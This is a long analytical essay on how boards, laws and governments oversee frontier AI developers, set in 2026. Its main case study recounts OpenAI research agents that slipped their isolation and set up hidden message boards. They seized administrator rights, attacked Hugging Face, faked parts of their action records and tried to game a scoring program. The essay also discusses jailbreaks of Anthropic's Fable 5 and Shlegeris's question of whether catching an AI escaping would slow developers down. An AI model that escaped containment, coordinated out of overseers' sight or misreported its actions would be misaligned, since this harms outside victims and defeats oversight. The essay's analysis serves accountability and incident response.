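OpenAI's directors have a duty to a mission. In an ordinary company, a director who wants to remove a successful chief executive has to explain how shareholders will gain. In 2023, OpenAI's directors only had to believe that the mission was at risk, which may be why they acted when the research suggests most boards would not. But their duty gave them no power over the people who had to carry out the decision.

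AI developers also lack a market price that tracks safety. Ordinary boards react to results from the past few years, and directors can learn from a falling share price about trouble that the chief executive hasn't mentioned. No similar measure falls when a developer stops monitoring its tests properly, and revenue may even rise if this saves time. Anthropic now has a share price, and OpenAI reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner. A safety problem will affect their share prices only if investors hear about it and expect it to cost the company money.

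Employees and investors also have far more leverage than in most companies. Lucian Taylor estimated that boards behave as though replacing a chief executive costs at least $200 million, which seems small compared with the loss of most of the staff that OpenAI's directors faced. Staff have a lot to lose too. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified in 2026 that his stake in the company was worth more than $50 million. In ordinary companies, investor pressure usually precedes a chief executive's departure, but at OpenAI it helped bring one back.

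But employees don't always want to move faster. Achiam also testified that in 2018 he had challenged Musk in front of the whole staff over what he saw as a reckless plan to race towards human-level AI, and the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra came from researchers. A committee that asks for a few weeks' delay will probably get it if the company's own researchers are worried, but if it tried to stop a model against the wishes of both the staff and the chief executive, it would face a revolt much more like the one in November 2023.

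## What counts as evidence that a safety decision has failed?

Until harm has occurred, an overseer usually has only evidence that is easy to explain away. In 2026, about six weeks before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw signs that such agents were getting round their restrictions. The public did not learn that staff had seen these signs until about six weeks after the attack.

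The outcome alone doesn't prove whether a decision was good or bad, because careful managers can approve a test that goes wrong and careless ones can get lucky. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) therefore want reviewers to check the record for whether managers disclosed the evidence, admitted what they were unsure of and answered warnings in writing. They want that record to start well before a release and include which incidents the company classed as minor.

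### Seven signals an overseer may receive

| Signal | Who usually sees it first | How management can dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| Realised harm | The victim | Our model didn't cause it, or the damage was small |
| Near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not | The developer's staff or monitoring software | The safeguards worked |
| Test result past a preset threshold | The developer's testers | The test exaggerates what the model can do in practice |
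| An outsider's finding | A researcher or outside evaluator | It makes no practical difference, or other models do the same |
| A whistleblower's report | A member of staff, then whoever they tell | They saw only part of the picture |
| Breach of the company's own safety framework | Safety or legal staff | The text doesn't cover this case |
| Missing information | Whoever asks for it | The work isn't finished, or it's confidential |

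Harm is the hardest evidence to deny, and often the only kind that outsiders see before management does. People still have to decide what to count. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes the attack as an incident because it did actual damage. If the agents had escaped without touching anyone else's computers, the same events might have counted only as a hazard.

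A near miss can be taken as evidence that the system nearly failed or that it held. An overseer can often tell which is closer to the truth by asking what ended the episode. If a safeguard stopped the model as its designers intended, management can reasonably say that the system held. In early July, OpenAI's staff discovered how far the company's agents had got largely because the agents had overloaded an internal service and knocked it offline. An overseer should not have been reassured by that discovery, because it came about by luck.

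A preset threshold lets people argue about its meaning before anyone has a financial stake in the answer. But the developer normally picks the threshold, writes the test and runs it. An outsider's finding is more independent, though the outsider may not know what other safeguards apply to the model. Disputes are then about how serious the finding is, as with the jailbreak that led Anthropic to withdraw a model in June 2026.

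Whistleblowers know the company from inside, but often only their own part of it, and a director who hears from one may have no way to check the claim. It is easier to establish that a company breached its safety framework than that its model is dangerous, though most of that advantage is lost if the framework is vaguely worded.

Missing information is the easiest signal to overlook. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. If Anthropic's directors had asked for a list of such incidents before the search, staff could have given them an empty one in good faith, so it would have been more useful to ask whether anyone had looked for them.

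### What developers must report, and how fast

Reporting laws decide which of these signals a government hears about. The main ones use different definitions and start different clocks.

| Rule | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident", meaning any of: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that leads to death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
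| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A "critical safety incident", in terms that largely follow California's | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident", meaning one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" |
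| EU code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Qualified alert under the EU AI Act | A warning from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or belongs under the stricter rules for models with systemic risk | None in the Act |

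The Paypers, a trade publication, points out that New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's. The definitions probably matter more. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, so most near misses don't qualify. Only the clause on deception covers cases where nobody was hurt, and it excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it.

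The Hugging Face attack shows how much room for interpretation that leaves. Nobody died, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The agents did fake parts of the records of their own work during a test meant to measure hacking, not deceit, so the deception clause seems to apply. But OpenAI could answer that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scoring program, and that a few small fakes don't amount to materially greater catastrophic risk. The company makes that judgment first, and California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so outsiders may never learn what it decided.

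The reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers an incident, which means when somebody recognises it as one, so an event that staff class as routine triggers no deadline. OpenAI's security staff looked into suspicious activity by its agents on June 27. If they had treated that as a critical safety incident, a California report would have been due by July 12, the second day of the attack. New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed on June 30, eleven days before the attack began.

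The EU code fits this attack best, because it names cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI signed the code in 2025. If the code's five-day deadline ran from July 20, when the company connected its agents with the attack, a report was due by July 25. But the company could also dispute that the code required a report, because the AI Act mainly covers models on the European market, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

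The qualified alert is the only item in the table that doesn't depend on a developer classifying its own behaviour. But the panel still needs a source to tell it about a risk, and in June it would have had little information to act on.

A scale is an alternative to these yes-or-no definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* sets out warning levels for loss of control, from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental compromise of the means of control). A company could attach duties to the low levels, such as telling a board committee within a day, without deciding whether the incident was a catastrophe.

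### The Hugging Face incident, signal by signal

The agents were copies of AI models that OpenAI was running on training tasks and tests, in environments meant to isolate them from each other and, in many cases, from the internet. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent left a message for other agents in an internal software service, and others soon used the service as a message board | Nobody, so far as OpenAI has disclosed | Nothing |
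| About May 26 | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw message-board activity and some of the forbidden access | No wider response that OpenAI has described |
| June 26–27 | Agents took administrator rights over the service, and a monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call responders, who traced the activity to a cybersecurity test | Advised that the test need not stop |
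| July 4–6 | The agents' activity crashed the service | Responders, who found the administrator-level break-in | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew of |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests | Leaders of incident response did not know what the message board signified | Let the tests run |
| July 8–10 | Agents built a new message board and got back onto the internet | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Nothing |
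| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intruder | Contained it |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public, but not whose agents had done it | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to the connection | Both companies | OpenAI stopped the test |
| July 21 | OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible | The public | |
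| July 25 | | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model, and of models derived from it |
| August 5 | OpenAI staff gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference | The public learned that the behaviour went back to May | |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators published reports | The public learned what staff had seen in May and June | |

OpenAI's staff treated the signs as minor at least twice, in May and on June 27, and on July 7 they judged that their repairs were good enough to start again. But a test of hacking ability is almost as likely to set off security alarms when everything is in order as when it isn't, so an alarm alone should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. The message board was stronger evidence of a problem, because agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were working together, and no part of the test called for that.

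By July 6 the responders had much stronger evidence, because they knew that agents had taken over a service the agents were only supposed to use. The responders fixed the weaknesses and reported one to the software's maker. They seem not to have asked why the agents kept looking for a way out, and within about a day of the restart the agents had found another one.

Information about the message board also failed to reach the leaders who could have delayed the restart. Responders had identified the board on June 27, and another team had noticed it a month earlier. Yet OpenAI says that on July 5 and 6 neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to these leaders, who were in charge of detecting and responding to incidents.

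OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) contrasts this admission with the decision of June 27. OpenAI also estimates that the software it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. Not For Private Gain points out that such monitoring was not running on these tests at the time.

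### Where the dates disagree

Published accounts of the incident differ on several dates, though most of the differences are harmless.

The incident's start date depends on which event one counts as the start. OpenAI's list of events includes an agent writing a file to the internal service on April 20, but its narrative begins with a failed attempt to get out on May 8. The first message to other agents came on May 12. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on the Black Hat talk, begins with a training run on May 7.

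OpenAI dates the restart of testing to July 7, while the outside investigators give July 7 in one place and July 8 in another. Time zones may explain the difference, since the agents' first successful connection to the internet after the restart came at 00:06 UTC on July 8, which was 5:06 p.m. on July 7 in San Francisco.

Willison also lists OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under July 16, but OpenAI's later and more detailed report puts it on July 17, which is the better date. OpenAI first got in touch as a worried customer. It realised that its own agents were the attackers only on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

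### What outsiders learned, and what they could not ask

The damage initially appeared smaller than it was. In July, Scientific American reported Hugging Face's statement that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal data. By the end of August, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. An official judging the severity of the failure on July 22 would have known about perhaps half of the damage.

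The best independent evidence is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

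Investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were mistakenly made impossible, and the attack grew out of the agents' search for a way to make the scoring program pass them anyway. Their written reasoning suggests that they wanted to learn how the scorer worked more than they wanted to steal the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record of their actions. All the fakes that investigators saw were small trials, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

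The investigators' findings are good evidence about the agents but almost no evidence about OpenAI's decisions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. METR gives the agreed period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. The investigators' scope excluded the events of May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. They therefore could not say whether someone should have stopped the tests in June, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

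OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says the company removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It admits it worried while drafting that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for its candour, but a regulator with a legal right to documents would not have to worry about being invited back.

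In late July, about a month before its findings came out, METR called for developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Security lapse or untrustworthy model?

On September 21, a panel of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly had set up published a brief on the incident. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarises it. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, named three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal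 and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had come together in a real system that summer.

The panel offers two readings of the events. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's findings of failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The more serious reading is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel concludes that stopping this attack does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents.

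The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which introduces its brief, that the brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. The brief reviews options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power without recommending any. It also notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is a good argument for sharing reports of near misses.

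In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a failure of the model. In their view, this makes company misconduct look like a technical problem and sidelines ordinary corporate liability. Their criticism of the panel's emphasis is fair, because people chose to run these tests with some safeguards off and then chose to resume them. But the panel does call poor cybersecurity the default interpretation, so the two sides disagree less than the critique's title suggests.

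An overseer needs to know which reading is right to decide when testing can safely resume. OpenAI can fix a badly sealed test environment and continue, but if training taught the models to cheat, better seals would only delay further incidents. OpenAI's own findings support parts of both readings. Its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and cheating became more common over the training runs that led up to the incident. But the company also says that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

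### Would catching a model in the act persuade a developer to stop?

In August 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, published an essay called *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He suspected that it might not. He imagined a company that already relies on huge numbers of AI workers for its research and catches one trying to escape. People who fear that AI systems may scheme against their makers would find this damning, because the other copies come from the same training. Their colleagues could reply that the model had got confused or had imitated something in its training data, and a single episode couldn't show who was right. Stopping would also be ruinously expensive and competitors would keep going, so the company might well fix the security flaw and carry on.

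Parts of 2026 went much as Shlegeris feared. OpenAI patched its systems on July 5 and 6 and resumed testing on July 7. In a later report, it attributed the agents' behaviour to an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That may be accurate, but it is also the kind of explanation Shlegeris predicted. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, which makes "outlier" harder to accept.

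The warning signs in May and June support his view less than they seem to. In his imaginary company, people understand what they have caught and argue about what it means. At OpenAI, the people who had seen parts of the evidence hadn't connected them, so they didn't have that argument. He may have been too optimistic to assume the evidence would reach the people in charge.

Events after July 20 count against the bleakest version of his argument. OpenAI shut down the research model and its derivatives, and in August it paused some of its other training for two weeks. But by then a victim had gone public, and 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists questions from Congress among the reactions. The model was also a prototype with no customers, so it was easier to give up than the workforce in Shlegeris's example. OpenAI restarted its largest training run two days after publishing its report.

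The best counterexample is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September because of how it behaved in internal tests. OpenAI had meant to sell the model, which is not known to have harmed anyone outside the company. No one can know whether OpenAI would have made the same choice in June, before its agents had attacked anyone.

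## Why did the US government force Anthropic to withdraw a model in June 2026?

The US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after officials heard that outside researchers had got past Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so on June 12, 2026, three days after launch, it switched both models off for everyone. Neither model had caused any known harm. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) call the ban the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

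The researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way to get past a model's safeguards by prompting it. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and they had been quarrelling about other things for months.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Donald Trump signed an order inviting developers to show the government powerful models up to 30 days before release |
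| June 9 | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic switched off both models |
| June 26 | The department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifted the controls on both models |
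| July 1 | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company offered it only to organisations that would use it for defence. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went on general sale.

Some officials had lost trust in Anthropic before the launch. Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to 12 American companies in April and later to about 40 more. It then sent the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, which officials approved. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic later added about 50 names, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says it quickly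 cut off a telecommunications company when officials asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

The government doesn't seem to have objected to Fable's release in advance, though the evidence for this comes from two people close to Anthropic. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites one as saying that the company had announced its plans to officials several times. The other told Reuters that officials had tested and approved Fable, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

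Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak within two days of the launch, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up with White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

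On June 12, officials told Anthropic to fix the flaw or take the model down. One official told Axios that they had spent hours trying to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to act but no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Trump had approved the decision.

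### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Export controls require companies to get a licence before they send certain sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Lutnick applied them through an "is informed" letter, which works as follows:

1. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, tells one company in writing that it needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation.
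2. The company must then get a licence before it exports the item. Lutnick's letter applied this to any access by a foreign national, anywhere in the world.
3. Under the *deemed export* rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents.

Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and some of its own staff were foreign nationals, so it could comply in time only by blocking Americans too.

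Press accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. A Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026) says he gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would get the models. Both accounts could be right if he named the legal ground for his order but not the facts behind it. Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details.

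Many lawyers doubt that export-control law authorized the order. Fable's users send questions over the internet and get answers, but never receive the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer from a model as a release of the model's technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that BIS lacked that power. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, while his order covered every foreigner.

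In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal authority more plausible. If Fable's answers gave people the information they needed to build tools for cyberattacks, the answers might count as controlled technology. But he thinks this would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards didn't work, and whether they worked is disputed.

The one lawsuit known to have challenged the order ended before a court ruled on the challenge. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic itself negotiated. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a long fight with the government could have interfered with the sale.

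### How serious was the jailbreak?

According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

Officials described a much more serious problem. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Officials also claimed they couldn't reach Dario Amodei because he was at a wellness retreat. People close to Anthropic deny that he was at a retreat or that the company refused, and say its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Anthropic kept the models available until it received the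 letter.

Anthropic then tested whether the jailbreak had given anyone a new ability. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All of the models Anthropic tried (at least eight), even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others mostly took its side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, though Anthropic had shown her the report. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The officials quoted in these accounts gave no technical evidence of anything more serious.

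If weaker models could do the same, withdrawing Fable would have prevented little harm. In the earlier example, a halt that prevented half the damage was justified once the chance that the release was unsafe passed 2%. But if attackers can switch to another model, the halt might prevent only 1% of the damage, and the overseer would have to be certain that the release was unsafe to justify it.

Officials could have made a better public argument for the order. Fable was fit for general sale only because its safeguards kept users away from Mythos's abilities. Even if one flaw in those safeguards exposed nothing important, others might have.

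Those safeguards use *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that watch conversations and block dangerous ones, but also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these extra refusals a safety margin, and replies that Amazon's method got past some of them without reaching the model's dangerous abilities. The company had also warned at launch that people would find jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Fable's own documentation reported one that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had developed within hours. If skilled testers nearly always find a jailbreak, one more is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, so an overseer needs to know what the jailbreak unlocks.

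The little that is public about the government's own tests points both ways. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), elsewhere in the department. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

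If both men's organisations are describing the same tests, the Commerce Department shut down a model whose safeguards its own experts thought were strong. But CAISI may have formed that view after June 12, and even very strong safeguards might be too weak for a model this capable. Anthropic is the only source for CAISI's conclusions. Lutnick's letter came only about a day after Jassy spoke with Bessent, so any evaluation of the jailbreak itself must have been quick.

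### Would the same standard halt every release?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. CNAS agrees that every model is vulnerable in principle. In April, UK AISI took only six hours to find a *universal jailbreak* for GPT-5.5, meaning one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, and the model was still on sale in June.

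However, the officials seem to have applied a narrower standard. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. By that standard, a jailbreak would matter only in a model at least as capable as Mythos, and few releases in June 2026 would have qualified. Anthropic's prediction was therefore exaggerated for the short term, though it would become more accurate as competitors caught up.

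Nobody outside the government knew what standard a model had to meet. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether his department had judged other models by the same standard and what would persuade him to lift the order. They also asked in their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether Anthropic had received a chance to fix the problem first.

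The jailbreak doesn't explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get past and was available only to chosen partners. The earlier quarrel over who those partners were seems a more likely reason. It would also explain why he restored Mythos 5 first, and only to organisations on a list attached to his letter.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of June 26 let a list of organisations use Mythos 5, and also allowed access for their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable stayed offline.

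He lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, gives the three commitments that Lutnick cited. Anthropic would:

- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick said his department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

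Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, which a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers. If other models could already do what Amazon's researchers got Fable to do, the new classifier adds very little protection for the public.

Anthropic's promises about future models could matter more. It said it would give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with the tests and tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. These promises don't set a level of safety that a model must reach or oblige Anthropic to wait for approval. But the government should know more before the next release, and it has shown that it can force Anthropic to withdraw a model if it dislikes what it finds.

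### Four criteria for scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. It began drafting a scale with four criteria, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
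| Breadth | It works on one narrow target | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works almost at once |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

In a later draft, Anthropic adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

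A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated level 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find the flaw before anyone else could, that jailbreak would have been serious, but today it would score zero for capability gain because every security scanner detects the flaw.

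If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding also belongs at level 0. Anthropic helped to write the scale, which is awkward because its own worst incident barely counts on it. But CNAS proposed similar criteria four days before Anthropic announced its own. CNAS would consider how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it survives long tasks, how dangerous the results are and how many people could use it. The proposals differ more on who should do the scoring. CNAS would give that job to CAISI and the National Security Agency.

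Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is reasonable for deciding whether to withdraw one model, but it could hide a growing danger from all models together. As they all get better at hacking, an ability that would alarm people today becomes normal, and a jailbreak that unlocks it scores lower.

### Acting before any known harm

The boards in the research mostly waited for losses or scandals before confronting management, whereas Lutnick acted on a private warning about a model that had been on sale for three days.

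It probably mattered that the warning came from Amazon's Jassy. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose if the company suffered, which made his warning more credible. Amazon also develops competing models, so it wasn't disinterested, but Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about every developer's most advanced models, not just Anthropic's. He could also speak directly to a member of the cabinet, whereas at OpenAI, word of the agents' message board didn't reach the leaders who could have delayed the tests.

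Unlike a company director, Lutnick also didn't need to win over colleagues who might side with the chief executive. Kessler confirmed that "is informed" letters don't need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which export licences do require. This made the order quicker to issue, but removed a chance for others to examine the evidence.

The withdrawal mainly hurt people other than Lutnick. Anthropic lost its best product for almost three weeks, and companies that had been using the models to find and fix their own security flaws had to stop. European politicians complained that Washington had a "kill switch" for technology their countries used. Lutnick had little to lose, so he could act on weak evidence, and the evidence here does look weak.

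CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, calling the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a fair and transparent process for doing so.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

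The US government also restricted OpenAI, though less severely. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, to only about 20 partners. The government had approved each of them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026).

OpenAI said it had shown officials the model beforehand and was limiting the release at their request. TechSpot, citing The Information, reported that the request arose from concerns at two White House offices, which handle cybersecurity and science policy. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to have time to spot threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model.

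No jailbreak or accident is known to have prompted this request. OpenAI said the model had improved most in cybersecurity, so its capabilities alone may have prompted the request. The government also intervened before the public release and asked for a delay with conditions rather than a withdrawal, so customers did not suddenly lose a product they had begun to rely on.

OpenAI complied but objected to the process. It said government approval of customers should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. It expected a wider release within weeks and thought cooperating was the quickest way to get one.

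The request was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's models. Kessler made the connection in July, when a congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". One order can therefore influence many later decisions without the government issuing another.

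### When the Pentagon wanted fewer limits

Earlier in 2026, the same administration had punished Anthropic for being too restrictive. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for controlling autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States.

When the talks failed, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. It also labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Herrera and Nolan say had never happened to an American business before. The label kept Anthropic's models out of the armed forces and barred defence contractors from using them in work for the Pentagon.

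Anthropic's two exceptions were a safety decision, because they restricted what people could do with its models, and the government was trying to reverse that decision. So outside overseers can push a developer towards more risk as well as less. The Pentagon had a serious argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armies fight, and like any customer it could refuse a contract whose terms it disliked. But the label went well beyond refusing to buy, because it also restricted what other companies could use.

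Anthropic challenged the label in court. Rozenshtein called the government's attempt legally dubious and wrote on June 15 that the company was still fighting it, so the dispute was unresolved when Lutnick sent his letter.

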